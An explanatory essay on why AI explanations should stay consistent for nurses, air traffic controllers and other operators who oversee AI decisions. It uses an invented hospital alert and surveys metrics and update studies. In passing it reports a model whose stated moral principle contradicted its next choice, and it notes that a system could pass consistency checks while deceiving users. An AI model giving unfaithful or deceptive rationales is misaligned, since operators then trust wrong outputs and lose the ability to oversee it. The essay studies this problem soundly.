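# Explanation consistency as a safety property for people who oversee AI decision systems

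## Operators, decision systems and explanations

An AI system's explanations are consistent when the reasons it gives agree across repeated runs on the same case, across similar cases and across successive versions of the system, and when each reason fits the decision it accompanies. This consistency matters most to people who supervise a system but see little of it beyond a recommendation and a short explanation. For example, a nurse reads an alert and a line about what triggered it, and an air traffic controller gets a proposed turn for an aircraft, perhaps with a diagram. The concern is that if the reasons keep changing in ways unrelated to the patients or the aircraft, these people will trust the system when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right, and somebody will get hurt. Anyone who finds this concern convincing has grounds to treat consistent explanations as part of a system's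 safety, much as they would treat a reliable sensor.

An operator is a person who uses or supervises an AI system's decisions and can accept, override or stop them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies operators by their distance from individual decisions. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Oversight from over the loop scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that AI agents ask their users for approval as they work, so ordinary users are now overseers too.

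### An invented hospital alert

In an invented example, far simpler than anything in real use, a hospital alert warns nurses when a patient may be deteriorating. Version 1 fires when heart rate and lactate are both high. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. After retraining, version 2 fires when lactate and breathing rate are both high. Three imaginary patients show what the change does.

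| Patient | Lactate | Heart rate | Breathing rate | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | high | normal | fires | silent |
| B | high | normal | high | silent | fires |
| C | high | high | high | fires | fires |

Patient C sets off the alert either way, but for different reasons.

The rule that turns measurements into alerts is the system's policy. Developers rarely write this rule by hand and instead use a training procedure to fit it to past records. (This policy is different from the hospital's written policy on who must answer an alert and how fast.) An update replaces one version of the policy with another, usually because of dataset shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it now receives. In the invented hospital, for example, doctors began giving many more patients a drug that slows the heart. Fewer deteriorating patients then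 had a fast pulse, so version 1 missed more of them, and the developers retrained the alert on newer records.

The people who order a change like this often don't have to work with the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that grew out of a research seminar, separates a real-time layer from slower ones. In its medical examples, a radiologist corrects errors in the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining performance over many cases and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer can demand retraining based on patient reports. After retraining, the radiologist works with a model that follows a different policy.

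Freezing the policy does not solve the problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits the second issue of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) to models that stay frozen after approval. EASA still expects manufacturers to keep checking whether the inputs in service have drifted from their design assumptions.

### The operator's four jobs

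An operator has to predict what the system will do, notice when it is wrong, intervene, and account for the outcome afterwards. Gaube and colleagues define oversight mainly in terms of noticing errors and intervening, with people monitoring a system and stepping in when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Being able to predict the system's behaviour makes this monitoring manageable.

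In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to find mistakes in an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as working out what the AI was good and bad at, then looking for points it had awarded unjustly. This suggests that operators short of time want a mental model, a learned picture of how the system behaves and when it errs, so they can predict where to look for mistakes. The study recorded what participants did and how they felt about it, but did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

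Gaube and colleagues use signal detection theory, the psychology of picking out a faint signal from noise, to explain how overseers notice errors. An overseer collects cues until there is enough reason to act. Each cue has to be available, and the overseer has to spot it and read it correctly. Cues include explanations, confidence scores and departures from the usual pattern of outputs. The overseer can err by letting a bad output through or by rejecting a good one, and the system's own answer can make the first error more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

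Researchers can measure reliance, meaning how often an operator acts on the system's recommendation, by recording the operator's decisions. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who guard drones against cyberattack made a decision before and after seeing the AI's advice and explanation. One score is how often participants switched their decision when they had started out wrong and the AI was right. The other is how often they kept their decision when they had started out right and the AI was wrong. A fall in the second score is a warning sign of over-reliance. The experiment measured trust separately, with a questionnaire, because a person can report little trust in a system and still routinely accept its recommendations.

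Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see that it needs changing, control over one's own conduct (not being exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. Explanations directly affect the second condition, but knowledge alone is not enough for someone to intervene. A nurse who understands that an alert is wrong will probably let it stand if her manager marks her down for each override.

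Operators most want explanations for the fourth job, at least in one small sample. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers about an imagined AI that spots two aircraft on conflicting paths and proposes a fix. The controllers considered eleven purposes an explanation might serve. All eight wanted one for writing a report afterwards, seven for justifying the decision to a supervisor, and six for understanding why two conflicts that looked alike had received different advice. Seven had no use for an explanation when the AI simply agreed with them.

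When the same controllers ranked the purposes by importance, they put safety first and reports and supervisors last, although with eight people the differences were not statistically significant. Two of them also liked the idea that the AI could word a report to protect them. An explanation that supports the operator's account of events may not be the one an investigator needs.

### Kinds of explanation

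An explanation is whatever the system, or a tool attached to it, gives as the reasons for a decision. Most explanations that operators see are one of four kinds, and patient A under version 1 can illustrate all four.

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, a common method, adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order. In this example, the output is 1 for an alert and 0 for no alert, and the starting point is a patient whose readings are all normal. Adding high lactate changes nothing if it comes before the high heart rate, but triggers the alert if it comes after. Each case covers half of the orders, so lactate scores (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. Heart rate scores 1/2 by the same reasoning, and breathing rate, which is normal, scores 0.

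A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the decision. An example is "There would have been no alert if the heart rate had been normal." A program finds such an explanation by searching for a small change to the input that produces a different output.

A rule explanation lists conditions that suffice for the decision, such as "lactate high and heart rate high". If the policy is a decision tree, a tool can take the rule from the branch that the case followed. For a more opaque policy, the tool fits a simple rule to the system's behaviour on many similar inputs.

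A rationale is an explanation that a language model writes in ordinary language, either in the same output as the decision or in reply to a later prompt. The rationale for Patient A's alert might mention a fast pulse and signs of poor circulation. Rationales are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but a model can write one without inspecting the computation that led to the decision. A rationale may therefore be low in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the decision.

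Operators may be unable to use an explanation even when its scores are correct. Fennedy and colleagues describe a European project, ARTIMATION, that used charts to show controllers why a program predicted a late take-off. Red bars marked factors that added delay, and green bars marked factors that reduced it. The project tried SHAP and two other methods. Controllers preferred one of the other two but criticized all three because the charts did not show why the chosen factors mattered operationally.

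### Explanations for operators, developers and auditors

EASA's aviation guidance distinguishes two kinds of explainability that much writing about explainable AI does not clearly separate. Development and post-operational explainability is for people who build a system, certify it, or examine what it did, such as accident investigators. EASA groups them together because they all want detail about the system's inner workings, including the model's limits, any bias in its data, and the cause of an incident. Pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers, who work with the system, need operational explainability, which helps them anticipate the system, understand its decisions and build trust in it.

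Explanations for investigators and pilots differ in timing as well as detail. An investigator can spend months studying a log, while a pilot may have only seconds. EASA accepts that an explanation may bring no benefit when time is critical.

EASA proposes five attributes for operational explanations: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Consistency is not among them, but parts of the guidance seem to depend on it. EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might include information on the system's "usual" way of reasoning, which presupposes that the system has one. It also describes "latent explainability", in which end users learn during their training how the system works and later use that knowledge to work out for themselves why it did something. The operator draws this kind of explanation from memory, so it stays correct only while the system behaves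 as it did in the training course, and no screen will show when it is out of date.

In June 2026, EASA put a proposed third issue of its guidance out for comment, extending the scope to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and that operators may trust them too much or too little. The paper lists these difficulties without connecting them.

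An investigator's needs are easier to specify. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) counts a robot's decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale. Each item gets a 1 if it is present and a 0 if it is missing, and the score is the product of the three, so a decision with any item missing scores 0. Because the score depends only on whether the items are present, a false rationale gets the same 1 as a true one.

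### What "safety property" means

In formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, a safety property is a guarantee that a system can never reach a specified bad state. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that never drives above the speed limit. It also describes two other families of definitions, safety against adversaries and safety with respect to the people who interact with a system.

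Explanation consistency fits the last of these better. For operators, a safety property is one whose failure can cause harm through their mistakes. In the hospital example, if nobody had rewritten the alert's text after the update, version 2 would fire for patient B and the screen would show "lactate and heart rate high". The nurse might then check the heart rate, find it normal and dismiss the alert as a glitch. The software's decision would have been right, and it would not have entered any state that an engineer would have listed as forbidden.

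This sense is weaker than the formal one, since harm need only be possible, but it is harder to establish because part of the causal chain runs through a person. Whether harm is possible also depends on the system around that person. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that individuals' bad decisions lead to accidents only when the structure of the whole system allows it. If a doctor reviews every high lactate result within the hour, the misleading text is a nuisance but does patient B no harm, whereas it is dangerous on a ward without that review.

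A formal requirement could state, for instance, that identical inputs to the same version of a system always yield identical explanations. Showing that a system violates this requirement means comparing explanations from two runs, whereas a single run that reaches a bad state is enough to violate an ordinary safety property. Computer scientists call requirements that compare runs hyperproperties. An operator working alone on one case would struggle to notice a violation. A proof that the requirement holds would not show whether violating it would have harmed anyone.

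"Explanation consistency as a safety property" is not a standard term in any of these fields. The idea combines research on human-AI teams, which covers prediction; work on accountability, which covers records and review; and studies of model updating, which cover what happens when a policy changes after people have learned the old one. Safety engineers have related ideas. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies an established hazard analysis method to AI agents and describes how an agent's failure to provide reasoning that supports operational decisions can lead to severe injury and death. That failure involves missing or useless reasoning rather than reasoning that changes.

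*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) assembles evidence that an AI can safely join human reviewers in evaluating tenders. Part of that evidence is an inconsistency rate of 2.8 per cent, under a preset limit of 5 per cent. The rate covers decisions, not explanations, so two reviewers who reached the same verdict for incompatible reasons would not raise it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes explanations in a set of questions for firms preparing to meet European legal duties of oversight. One question is whether overseers know the risks of relying on a hiring system's scores without checking, among other things, the "consistency of explanations".

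## What it means for explanations to be consistent

When someone gives a reason for a choice, people usually expect it to apply to similar choices later. If a guest chooses sausages over chicken, saying "I prefer sausages to poultry", the host will expect the same choice next time. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce an argument by Simon Myers, who works on mathematical genomics, and Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist. Myers and Chater argue that an explanation creates an implicit contract that what the speaker later says and does will fit it. They say this contract lets people trust each other and work together, and that it should apply to AI explanations too.

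Myers and Chater point out in an article for Warwick Business School that people often invent plausible reasons after the fact without knowing it, so the argument does not assume that people report their own thinking accurately. Listeners cope by asking what would have changed the decision and by objecting when an answer contradicts an earlier one. Myers and Chater want users to question AI systems in the same way. *It takes two to tango*, a CORDIS progress report on the European research project to which Chater belongs, describes a similar aim of building systems that justify their decisions in an exchange with the user, without full transparency about their internals. Myers and Chater add that a system could pass every such check and still be deceiving its users.

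Readers form expectations from a chart of SHAP scores even if it comes with no promise, and those expectations are what matter here. A nurse who has seen "lactate and heart rate high" on forty alerts will come to use it as a rule, whatever the developers meant by it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as successful if the system's further behaviour doesn't contradict the reader's mental model. This success is provisional, because it depends on how hard anyone has looked for a contradiction.

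### Applying an explanation to another case

Dix and colleagues write d_X for the system's decision on case X and e_X for the explanation that comes with it. They write e_X[Y] for the explanation of X applied to another case, Y. If the explanation can serve as a rule, e_X[Y] is the decision the rule gives for Y. The symbol ∼ means "fits", ≁ means "apparently contradicts", and a prime marks decisions and explanations from after an update.

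*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Anyone who applies that explanation to penguins will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well.

In the invented hospital, suppose version 1 explains patient A's alert with the rule "lactate high and heart rate high". Patient C has both signs, so the rule implies an alert, and version 1 gives one. Patient B has high lactate but a normal heart rate. A nurse who reads the rule as complete expects no alert for B, and version 1 gives none. A nurse who reads it as one sufficient condition among several can't tell from the rule whether B will get an alert. Chen and colleagues call such a case unsimulatable and leave it out of their scoring.

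Feature attributions are even harder to apply from one case to another. If we apply patient A's SHAP scores to patient B's two abnormal readings, lactate gets 1/2 and breathing rate gets 0. The total is 1/2, halfway between no alert (0) and an alert (1).

Inconsistency therefore depends partly on how the operator reads the explanation, and Dix and colleagues accept that it is ultimately a matter of human judgement. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by asking annotators only whether an explanation logically entails an answer. The annotators still reached only moderate agreement on general-knowledge questions, and less on a task in which the model picks the better of two replies.

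### Five relations

The simplest comparison is between two runs of the same case on the same version. Version 1 always fires for patient C, but the explanation may vary because some SHAP tools try only a random sample of the possible orders. A tool that tried a single order would give the full score of 1 to whichever of lactate and heart rate it added second, and 0 to the other. Two nurses who look up the same alert could then see opposite explanations, even though the policy has not changed. Rationales can also vary between runs, because language models usually generate text with some randomness.

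An operator may also compare similar cases under one version. Suppose the screen shows a counterfactual explanation for each of two patients. Patient A would have had no alert with a normal heart rate, and patient C would have had none with normal lactate. Both explanations are true because version 1 gives an alert only when both signs are abnormal, so each also fits the other patient's alert. The explanations are therefore consistent about the decision but seem to give different reasons for it (d_C ∼ e_A[C] but e_A ≁ e_C).

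An earlier explanation can conflict with a later decision. If patient A's screen had shown only "lactate high", a nurse would expect an alert for patient B, whose lactate is also high. Version 1 gives no alert, so its decision for B conflicts with the explanation for A (d_B ≁ e_A[B]).

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real instance of inconsistency. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to carry straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that the model would carry straight on again.

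After an update, an operator can compare the old and new versions of the system on the same case. Patient A loses the alert, so the decision has changed (d′_A ≠ d_A). Patient C keeps the alert, but for a different reason (d′_C = d_C, e′_C ≁ e_C). Patient C's case therefore lacks explanation stability, the kind of consistency in which the explanation of a case stays the same through an update.

The nurse is more likely to notice the change for C, whose alert now comes with different text. A now gets no alert, and the screen shows explanations only for alerts, so she will notice that change only if she remembers how version 1 handled patients like A.

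Finally, parts of a single explanation may contradict each other. Dix and colleagues call agreement between these parts "intra-response consistency" and agreement among separate explanations and decisions "inter-response consistency". For example, a rationale for patient C might list the fast pulse as a reason for the decision in its first sentence and as irrelevant in its last. An explanation can also be inconsistent with the decision it explains (d_X ≁ e_X[X]), as with the outdated text on patient B's alert. A nurse can catch either fault from one alert and one patient's readings, whereas the other comparisons require a memory or record of something earlier.

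### Measuring agreement between two explanations

Several of the common formulas come from research on a slightly different problem, in which two explanation methods disagree about the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-one said that two methods disagree when they pick different top features, 19 when they give a feature opposite signs, and 18 when they order the top features differently. Signs are opposite if, for example, a past bankruptcy counts towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in the other. All but one of the data scientists thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so the researchers built measures that compare the top features, their order and their signs.

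Patient C's SHAP scores before and after the update can serve as a worked example.

| Reading | Score under version 1 | Score under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heart rate | 1/2 | 0 |
| Breathing rate | 0 | 1/2 |

Top-k feature agreement is the fraction of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations share. With k = 2, the top features are lactate and heart rate for version 1, and lactate and breathing rate for version 2. They share one of the two, so the agreement is 0.5. This is the lowest possible score here, even though it is halfway between 0 and 1, because any two pairs drawn from three readings have at least one reading in common.

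Feature agreement also doesn't account for the order of the features or the direction of their effects. Krishna and colleagues therefore proposed stricter versions, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also uses. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it pushes the decision in the same direction in both explanations. Signed rank agreement counts it only if both conditions hold.

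Rank correlation compares the whole order of the features. Spearman's coefficient runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for an exact reversal, and tied features get the average of their ranks. Under version 1, lactate and heart rate tie and get 1.5 each, while breathing rate gets 3. Under version 2, lactate and breathing rate get 1.5 each and heart rate gets 3. The mean rank is 2, so the deviations, in the order of the table, are (−0.5, −0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.75. Dividing by 1.5, the sum of squares of either list, gives a correlation of −0.5.

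Drift is one minus this correlation, here 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) uses the measure to follow text classifiers through training, averaging it over a fixed set of 500 examples, but drops the signs of the scores before calculating drift. If a hospital tool did the same, a fast pulse could switch from favouring an alert to counting against one, and the measure would show no drift as long as the scores kept their sizes. Drift also depends on which tool produces the scores.

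Keeping the examples fixed matters because explanations can change when the examples do, even if the system stays the same. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) addresses this by explaining each month's transactions with two models. One is trained once, on the first three months, so any change in its explanations comes from the data. The other is retrained every month, so its explanations also reflect changes to the model.

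Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores. Scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have the same order as scores of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, so the correlation is 1, although the second explanation gives almost all the weight to one reading. Krishna and colleagues had good reason to ignore size when comparing different methods. When one method explains two versions of the same system, the sizes are often comparable, so ignoring them loses information.

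The ranking of features can also stay steady while the influence of the top features changes. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tracked an unchanging fraud detector over four successive periods. The rank correlation between neighbouring periods stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. Ozechi also replaced each transaction's five top-ranked features with typical values to measure how far the detector's score moved. The score moved 9.1 per cent less in the last period than in the first, a decline the correlations did not reflect.

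### Measuring whether explanations predict decisions

Researchers can compare earlier explanations with later decisions by calculating the share of those decisions that the explanations predict. If version 1's rule is read as complete, it means that the system alerts when lactate and heart rate are both high and otherwise does not. This rule predicts all three of version 1's decisions. For version 2, it predicts alerts for A and C and no alert for B, but only the prediction for C is correct, so the share falls to 1/3. A nurse who reads the rule as merely sufficient for an alert makes no prediction for B and gets one out of two right.

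Chen and colleagues' main measure, simulation precision, leaves out cases without a prediction, as this nurse does. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80 per cent on questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would score 50. Simulation precision favours narrow explanations, because one that covers only patients exactly like A has few chances to fail. Chen and colleagues therefore also report generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the cases an explanation covers.

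A high share may also mean only that the decisions are easy to guess. On a ward where 95 patients in 100 set off no alert, someone who ignores the explanations and always predicts silence will be right 95 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement the explanations deliver:

(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

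If prediction accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the explanation has delivered 0.06/0.20 = 0.3 of the possible improvement. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of neighbouring cases, explanations delivered between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

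Inconsistency between reruns limits this score, since nobody can reliably predict a model that changes its answer at random. Mayne and colleagues calculated that, for one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor who knew its most common answer to every question would score 78 per cent. The model's explanations scored 36 per cent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The score also depends on who is predicting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two language models' explanations did not help other models predict their behaviour. After further training, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they were confident and specific but often wrong. A score from a panel of language models may therefore be a poor guide to what a nurse would predict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026)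 tested whether seeing explanations improved the predictions of people as well as language models. Mayne and colleagues describe those results as positive.

### What consistency is not

Patient C's case shows that decisions can be consistent even when explanations are not. Accuracy is separate from both, because it concerns whether the patient is really deteriorating. Version 1, for example, could have explained every alert the same way while missing more and more patients on the drug that slows the heart.

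An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being consistent with the system's other answers. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When they asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no. The first explanation was true and logical, but it misled anyone who used it to predict the next answer. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between an explanation's plausibility and its precision. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to improve consistency. Consistency also does not guarantee faithfulness, since a system can give the same false reason every time.

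Robustness means that small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four requirements. The other three are that explanations stay steady when two inputs carry the same information (such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit), when developers retrain the model, and when the data shift slightly. Each requirement gets a reliability score of 1/(1 + drift), so Patient C's drift of 1.5 would give 0.4. But the retraining requirement covers only updates that barely change the system's predictions, and the hospital's update changed the decision for two of the three patients.

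An explanation can also be too robust. Suppose a heart rate counts as high from 110 beats a minute. If the heart rate of a patient with high lactate rises from 109 to 111, the decision and the explanation should both change. If the explanation stayed the same, it would no longer fit the decision.

### Three hard cases

Dix and colleagues' definitions identify changes in a decision or its explanation, but not whether a change is justified. In one of their examples, a doctor changes a treatment after reading a new article in *The Lancet*, which their notation classes as an inconsistent decision (d′_X ≠ d_X). In another, a nutritionist who has always recommended a varied diet for its vitamins now recommends it for its effect on gut bacteria, so the decision is the same but the explanation is new. Few people would call either of them unreliable. Jacovi and colleagues likewise do not count a contradiction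 as a failure, because it can prompt the person to correct their mental model.

If the doctor mentions the article when she changes her advice, the implicit contract that Myers and Chater describe can still hold, because the patient can see both pieces of advice as following the evidence. A patient who hears only the new advice cannot tell whether the doctor is responding to new evidence or has forgotten what she said last month. The nurse is in much the same position when version 2 is silent for patient A.

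Some reasons hold only locally. In another of Dix and colleagues' examples, a man praises the Fiat 500 for being small and later says he would like a Humvee, a very large off-road vehicle. He may want a small car only because he has to park at work. A pulse of 130 is a good reason for an alert in a resting adult but is normal in a newborn. It makes sense to call a local reason inconsistent only if the two cases are close enough, and Dix and colleagues suggest measuring closeness with the explanation's own feature scores. They square the difference between the two cases on each feature, multiply it by that feature's score, and add the results. Suppose a high reading counts as 1 and a normal one as 0. The distance between patients A and C is then 0 under version 1's scores, because they differ only in breathing rate, which has a score of 0. Under version 2's scores, the distance is 1/2.

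Under this method, an explanation partly determines which cases can count against it. If a faulty explanation gave age a high score, the method would treat old and young patients as too different to compare, and contradictions between them would no longer count. A developer could dismiss almost any contradictory case as outside the explanation's range. To prevent this, someone has to set the range before the next case arrives.

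Two reasons may also differ because they answer different questions. A man says he likes a blue Fiat 500 because it is small, and later that he likes a blue Mini because it is blue. Dix and colleagues suggest that he may have been comparing the Fiat with an SUV and the Mini with one in red, white and blue stripes. They leave such contrastive explanations to future work, and their notation does not record what a case is compared with.

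The counterfactual explanations for patients A and C, one citing heart rate and the other lactate, could differ for the same reason. If the nurse asks why version 1 fired for C and not for B, the answer is heart rate. If she asks why it fired for C and not for a patient with a fast pulse and normal lactate, the answer is lactate. With k = 1, these two answers have a feature agreement of 0, the worst possible score, although a nurse who knew both questions would find nothing wrong.

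## The argument that operators must be able to predict the system

The most intuitive case for consistent explanations starts from the operator's shortage of time. It has five premises:

1. Operators cannot check every case themselves.
2. They therefore use a mental model to decide which recommendations to accept.
3. The system's explanations shape that mental model.
4. Inconsistent explanations spoil it.
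5. An operator with a spoiled mental model accepts wrong recommendations and overrides right ones.

If all five claims are true, inconsistent explanations cause wrong decisions, and some of those made in a hospital or a control tower will injure people. The claims are all about how people behave, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

People in many jobs lack the time to check every output, as Faas and colleagues' participants found when they tried to check every student answer. But the argument doesn't apply where checking is quick and easy. For example, a nurse who can look in on the patient after every alert has little need to predict which alerts will be wrong.

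Operators seem to like systems they can predict. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, describes a psychiatric decision aid that doctors felt comfortable using, partly because its recommendations "never surprised" them, as one put it. But the argument is about operators' decisions, and a doctor who is comfortable with a system may still accept its bad recommendations.

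A doctor who reads a system's recommendation before deciding needs to predict whether it is right, not what it will be. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a mental model of how a system works from a mental model of when it errs, and points out that an explanation can describe how the system works without making clear when it will fail.

An operator who has only the explanation must work out the likely errors herself. In the invented hospital, the explanation "lactate high and heart rate high" doesn't show that version 1 misses patients on the drug that slows the heart. A nurse could work this out only if she knows what the drug does and who is taking it. How much she learns about the alert's errors from its explanations therefore depends on what she already knows about the patients.

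### Learning when a system errs

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn a system's errors with a web game called CAJA. The player works on an imaginary assembly line with an AI called Marvin, which labels each object as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button that always gives the correct one. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. On average, accepting therefore earns money only when Marvin is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The game assigns the true labels at random, so players cannot learn to spot defects themselves and can do well only by learning when Marvin errs.

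The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. On average, the workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as they played. In one worker's game, Marvin got every small circle wrong. She learned to override small red circles after losing money on one, but kept accepting labels for small blue circles until she lost money on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she overrode every small circle, whatever its colour. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

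Some patterns of error were easier to learn than others. Workers scored higher when one description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's errors than when two were needed, such as "red squares" and "small circles". Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, which gave workers more possible patterns to consider.

Randomness in Marvin's errors made the biggest difference. In some conditions, Marvin was always right outside the described group and wrong on 70 or 85 per cent of the objects inside it. The share of workers who chose the better action still rose over time. In another condition, Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of objects inside the group and 15 per cent of those outside it. The share choosing the better action then stayed close to 50 per cent, and workers showed hardly any learning. These results may overstate how well the workers learned, because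 the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not playing seriously. That probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn.

People can learn when a system errs, at least if the errors follow a simple pattern that they can see. Outside a game, errors may look random even when they are not. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a system that uses information its operator lacks, so it can distinguish between two patients who look the same to her. An operator in this position already has a poor mental model of the system, so inconsistent explanations can do it little harm. But an explanation could also help her the most, by naming the reading that differs between the two patients.

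### How a better system can make a worse team

An update can invalidate what the operator has learned. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital after discharge. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make the wrong decision for some of them.

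The researchers tested this with CAJA and published a longer account as *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Workers played 150 rounds. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, and an update halfway through raised this to 85 per cent. For one group, the errors became rarer but kept the same pattern. For another, they were limited to part of the old pattern, for example only small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For the last group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

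This last group did worse than workers who had no update, although their Marvin was more accurate. Workers whose update introduced no new errors did better than those without one. A worker who had learned nothing and accepted every label would have gained from any of the updates, with average earnings per round rising from 0 cents (0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0) to 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1). The incompatible update hurt workers because it made their knowledge of the old errors out of date.

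Scores dropped after the update and then levelled off as workers learned the new pattern, so part of the loss was temporary. In a hospital, mistakes made while staff relearned the system would affect patients.

#### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

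Suppose all three patients in the invented hospital really are deteriorating. Version 1 is right about A and C, and version 2 is right about B and C. The two versions are equally accurate, but version 2 keeps only one of version 1's two correct decisions, so the score is 1/2.

Suppose an operator and a system handle 1,000 cases together. The old version of the system is right on 800 of them, and the operator has learned which ones. The operator accepts the recommendation on those 800 and correctly handles the other 200 alone. The new version is right on 850 cases but wrong on 60 of the old 800. The operator still accepts the recommendation on the same 800 cases, so the team now makes 60 errors where it used to make none.

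| Cases | Operator's habit | Old version right | New version right | Team right before | Team right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | accepts | 800 | 740 | 800 | 740 |
| 200 | handles alone | 0 | 110 | 200 | 200 |
| All 1,000 | | 800 | 850 | 1,000 | 940 |

The compatibility score is 740/800 = 0.925. The system gets 50 more cases right than before, and the team gets 60 fewer.

As long as the operator's habits stay the same, the team gets 200 + 800C cases right, a formula that does not include the new version's overall accuracy. If the new version had also solved all 200 of the old problem cases, it would have been right on 940, but the team would still have scored 940, because the operator never accepts its advice on those 200. In this example, C cannot fall below 0.8125, because at least 650 of the new version's 850 correct answers must be among the 800 cases the old version got right.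 At that minimum, the team would get 850 cases right, the same as the new version alone.

The 60 extra errors are all wrong acceptances. The operator also does unnecessary work on the 110 cases that the new version has learned to solve. If the operator were right only 90 per cent of the time when working alone, about 11 of those cases would be wrong overrides, in which the operator replaced the system's right answer with a wrong one. The team would go from 980 correct cases to 920, again a loss of 60.

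Whether 60 errors in 1,000 matter depends on what each one costs. Under CAJA's payoffs, the operator earned 800 × 4 = 3,200 cents before the update and 740 × 4 − 60 × 16 = 2,000 cents after it. Earnings fell by 37.5 per cent while correct decisions fell by 6 per cent, because each wrong acceptance cancels the gain from four right ones.

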